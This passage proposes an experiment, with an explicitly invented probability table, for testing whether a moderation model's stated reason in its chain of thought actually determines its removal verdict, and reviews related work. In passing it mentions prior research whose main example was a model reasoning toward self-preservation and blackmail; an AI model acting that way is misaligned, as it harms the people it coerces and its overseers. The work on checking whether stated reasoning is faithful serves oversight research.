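### An experiment for one stated reason

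To get both scores for the moderation model's statement that the address puts the resident at risk, a researcher could start with posts on which the model is undecided when it answers immediately. The researcher would then sample many chains of thought, find those that state the reason before the verdict, and remove any words that announce the verdict, such as "so the post should come down".

The probabilities in the table are invented. Where the model continues its reasoning, they are the share of continuations that end in "remove".

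| What the model has before its verdict | Probability of "remove" |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning up to and including the reason, then a new continuation | 0.90 |
| The same, with the reason deleted and kept out of the continuation | 0.60 |
| The same, with a factual sentence deleted and kept out instead | 0.86 |
| Only the reason, then an immediate verdict | 0.80 |
| Only a different reason for removal, of the same length | 0.55 |
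| Only an unrelated sentence of the same length | 0.42 |
| No reasoning | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the factual sentence. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The full reasoning raises the probability by 0.50, from 0.40 to 0.90, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.80. The unrelated sentence shows that extra text explains little of this effect. The different reason is the most demanding control. If it had also raised the probability to 0.80, the model would probably respond to any argument for removal, and citing the risk to the resident would be no more accurate than citing another argument.

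A sentence on its own can also be an unusual input, so the researcher should prefer chains of thought that happen to begin with the reason. Repeating the runs on posts that the model keeps would show whether the method also works for reasons against removal. If a chain of thought states several reasons, the researcher should also delete them in pairs to see whether one can replace the other.

Researchers have done parts of this separately. Macar and colleagues deleted stated reasons, kept them from returning and measured the outcomes, but their main example was self-preservation, not a moral principle given as the reason for a verdict. Their divergence measure also ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a reason that supported blackmail from one that discouraged it. *MoReBench* showed that a complete moral argument can determine a choice. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral deliberation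 with a non-moral task of matched length and controlled for simply making the norm salient. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares moral judgements with and without thinking in five frontier models, which corresponds to the first and last rows of the table.

No published study seems to have kept a single moral reason, removed everything else and compared the result with an alternative reason of the same length. None seems to have used resampling to report both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the same moral reason, either. Both tests are feasible with an open model, since Macar and colleagues have released their code. Generating hundreds of continuations for every sentence would take too much compute for routine moderation, but a platform could run the tests on a sample of its removals.
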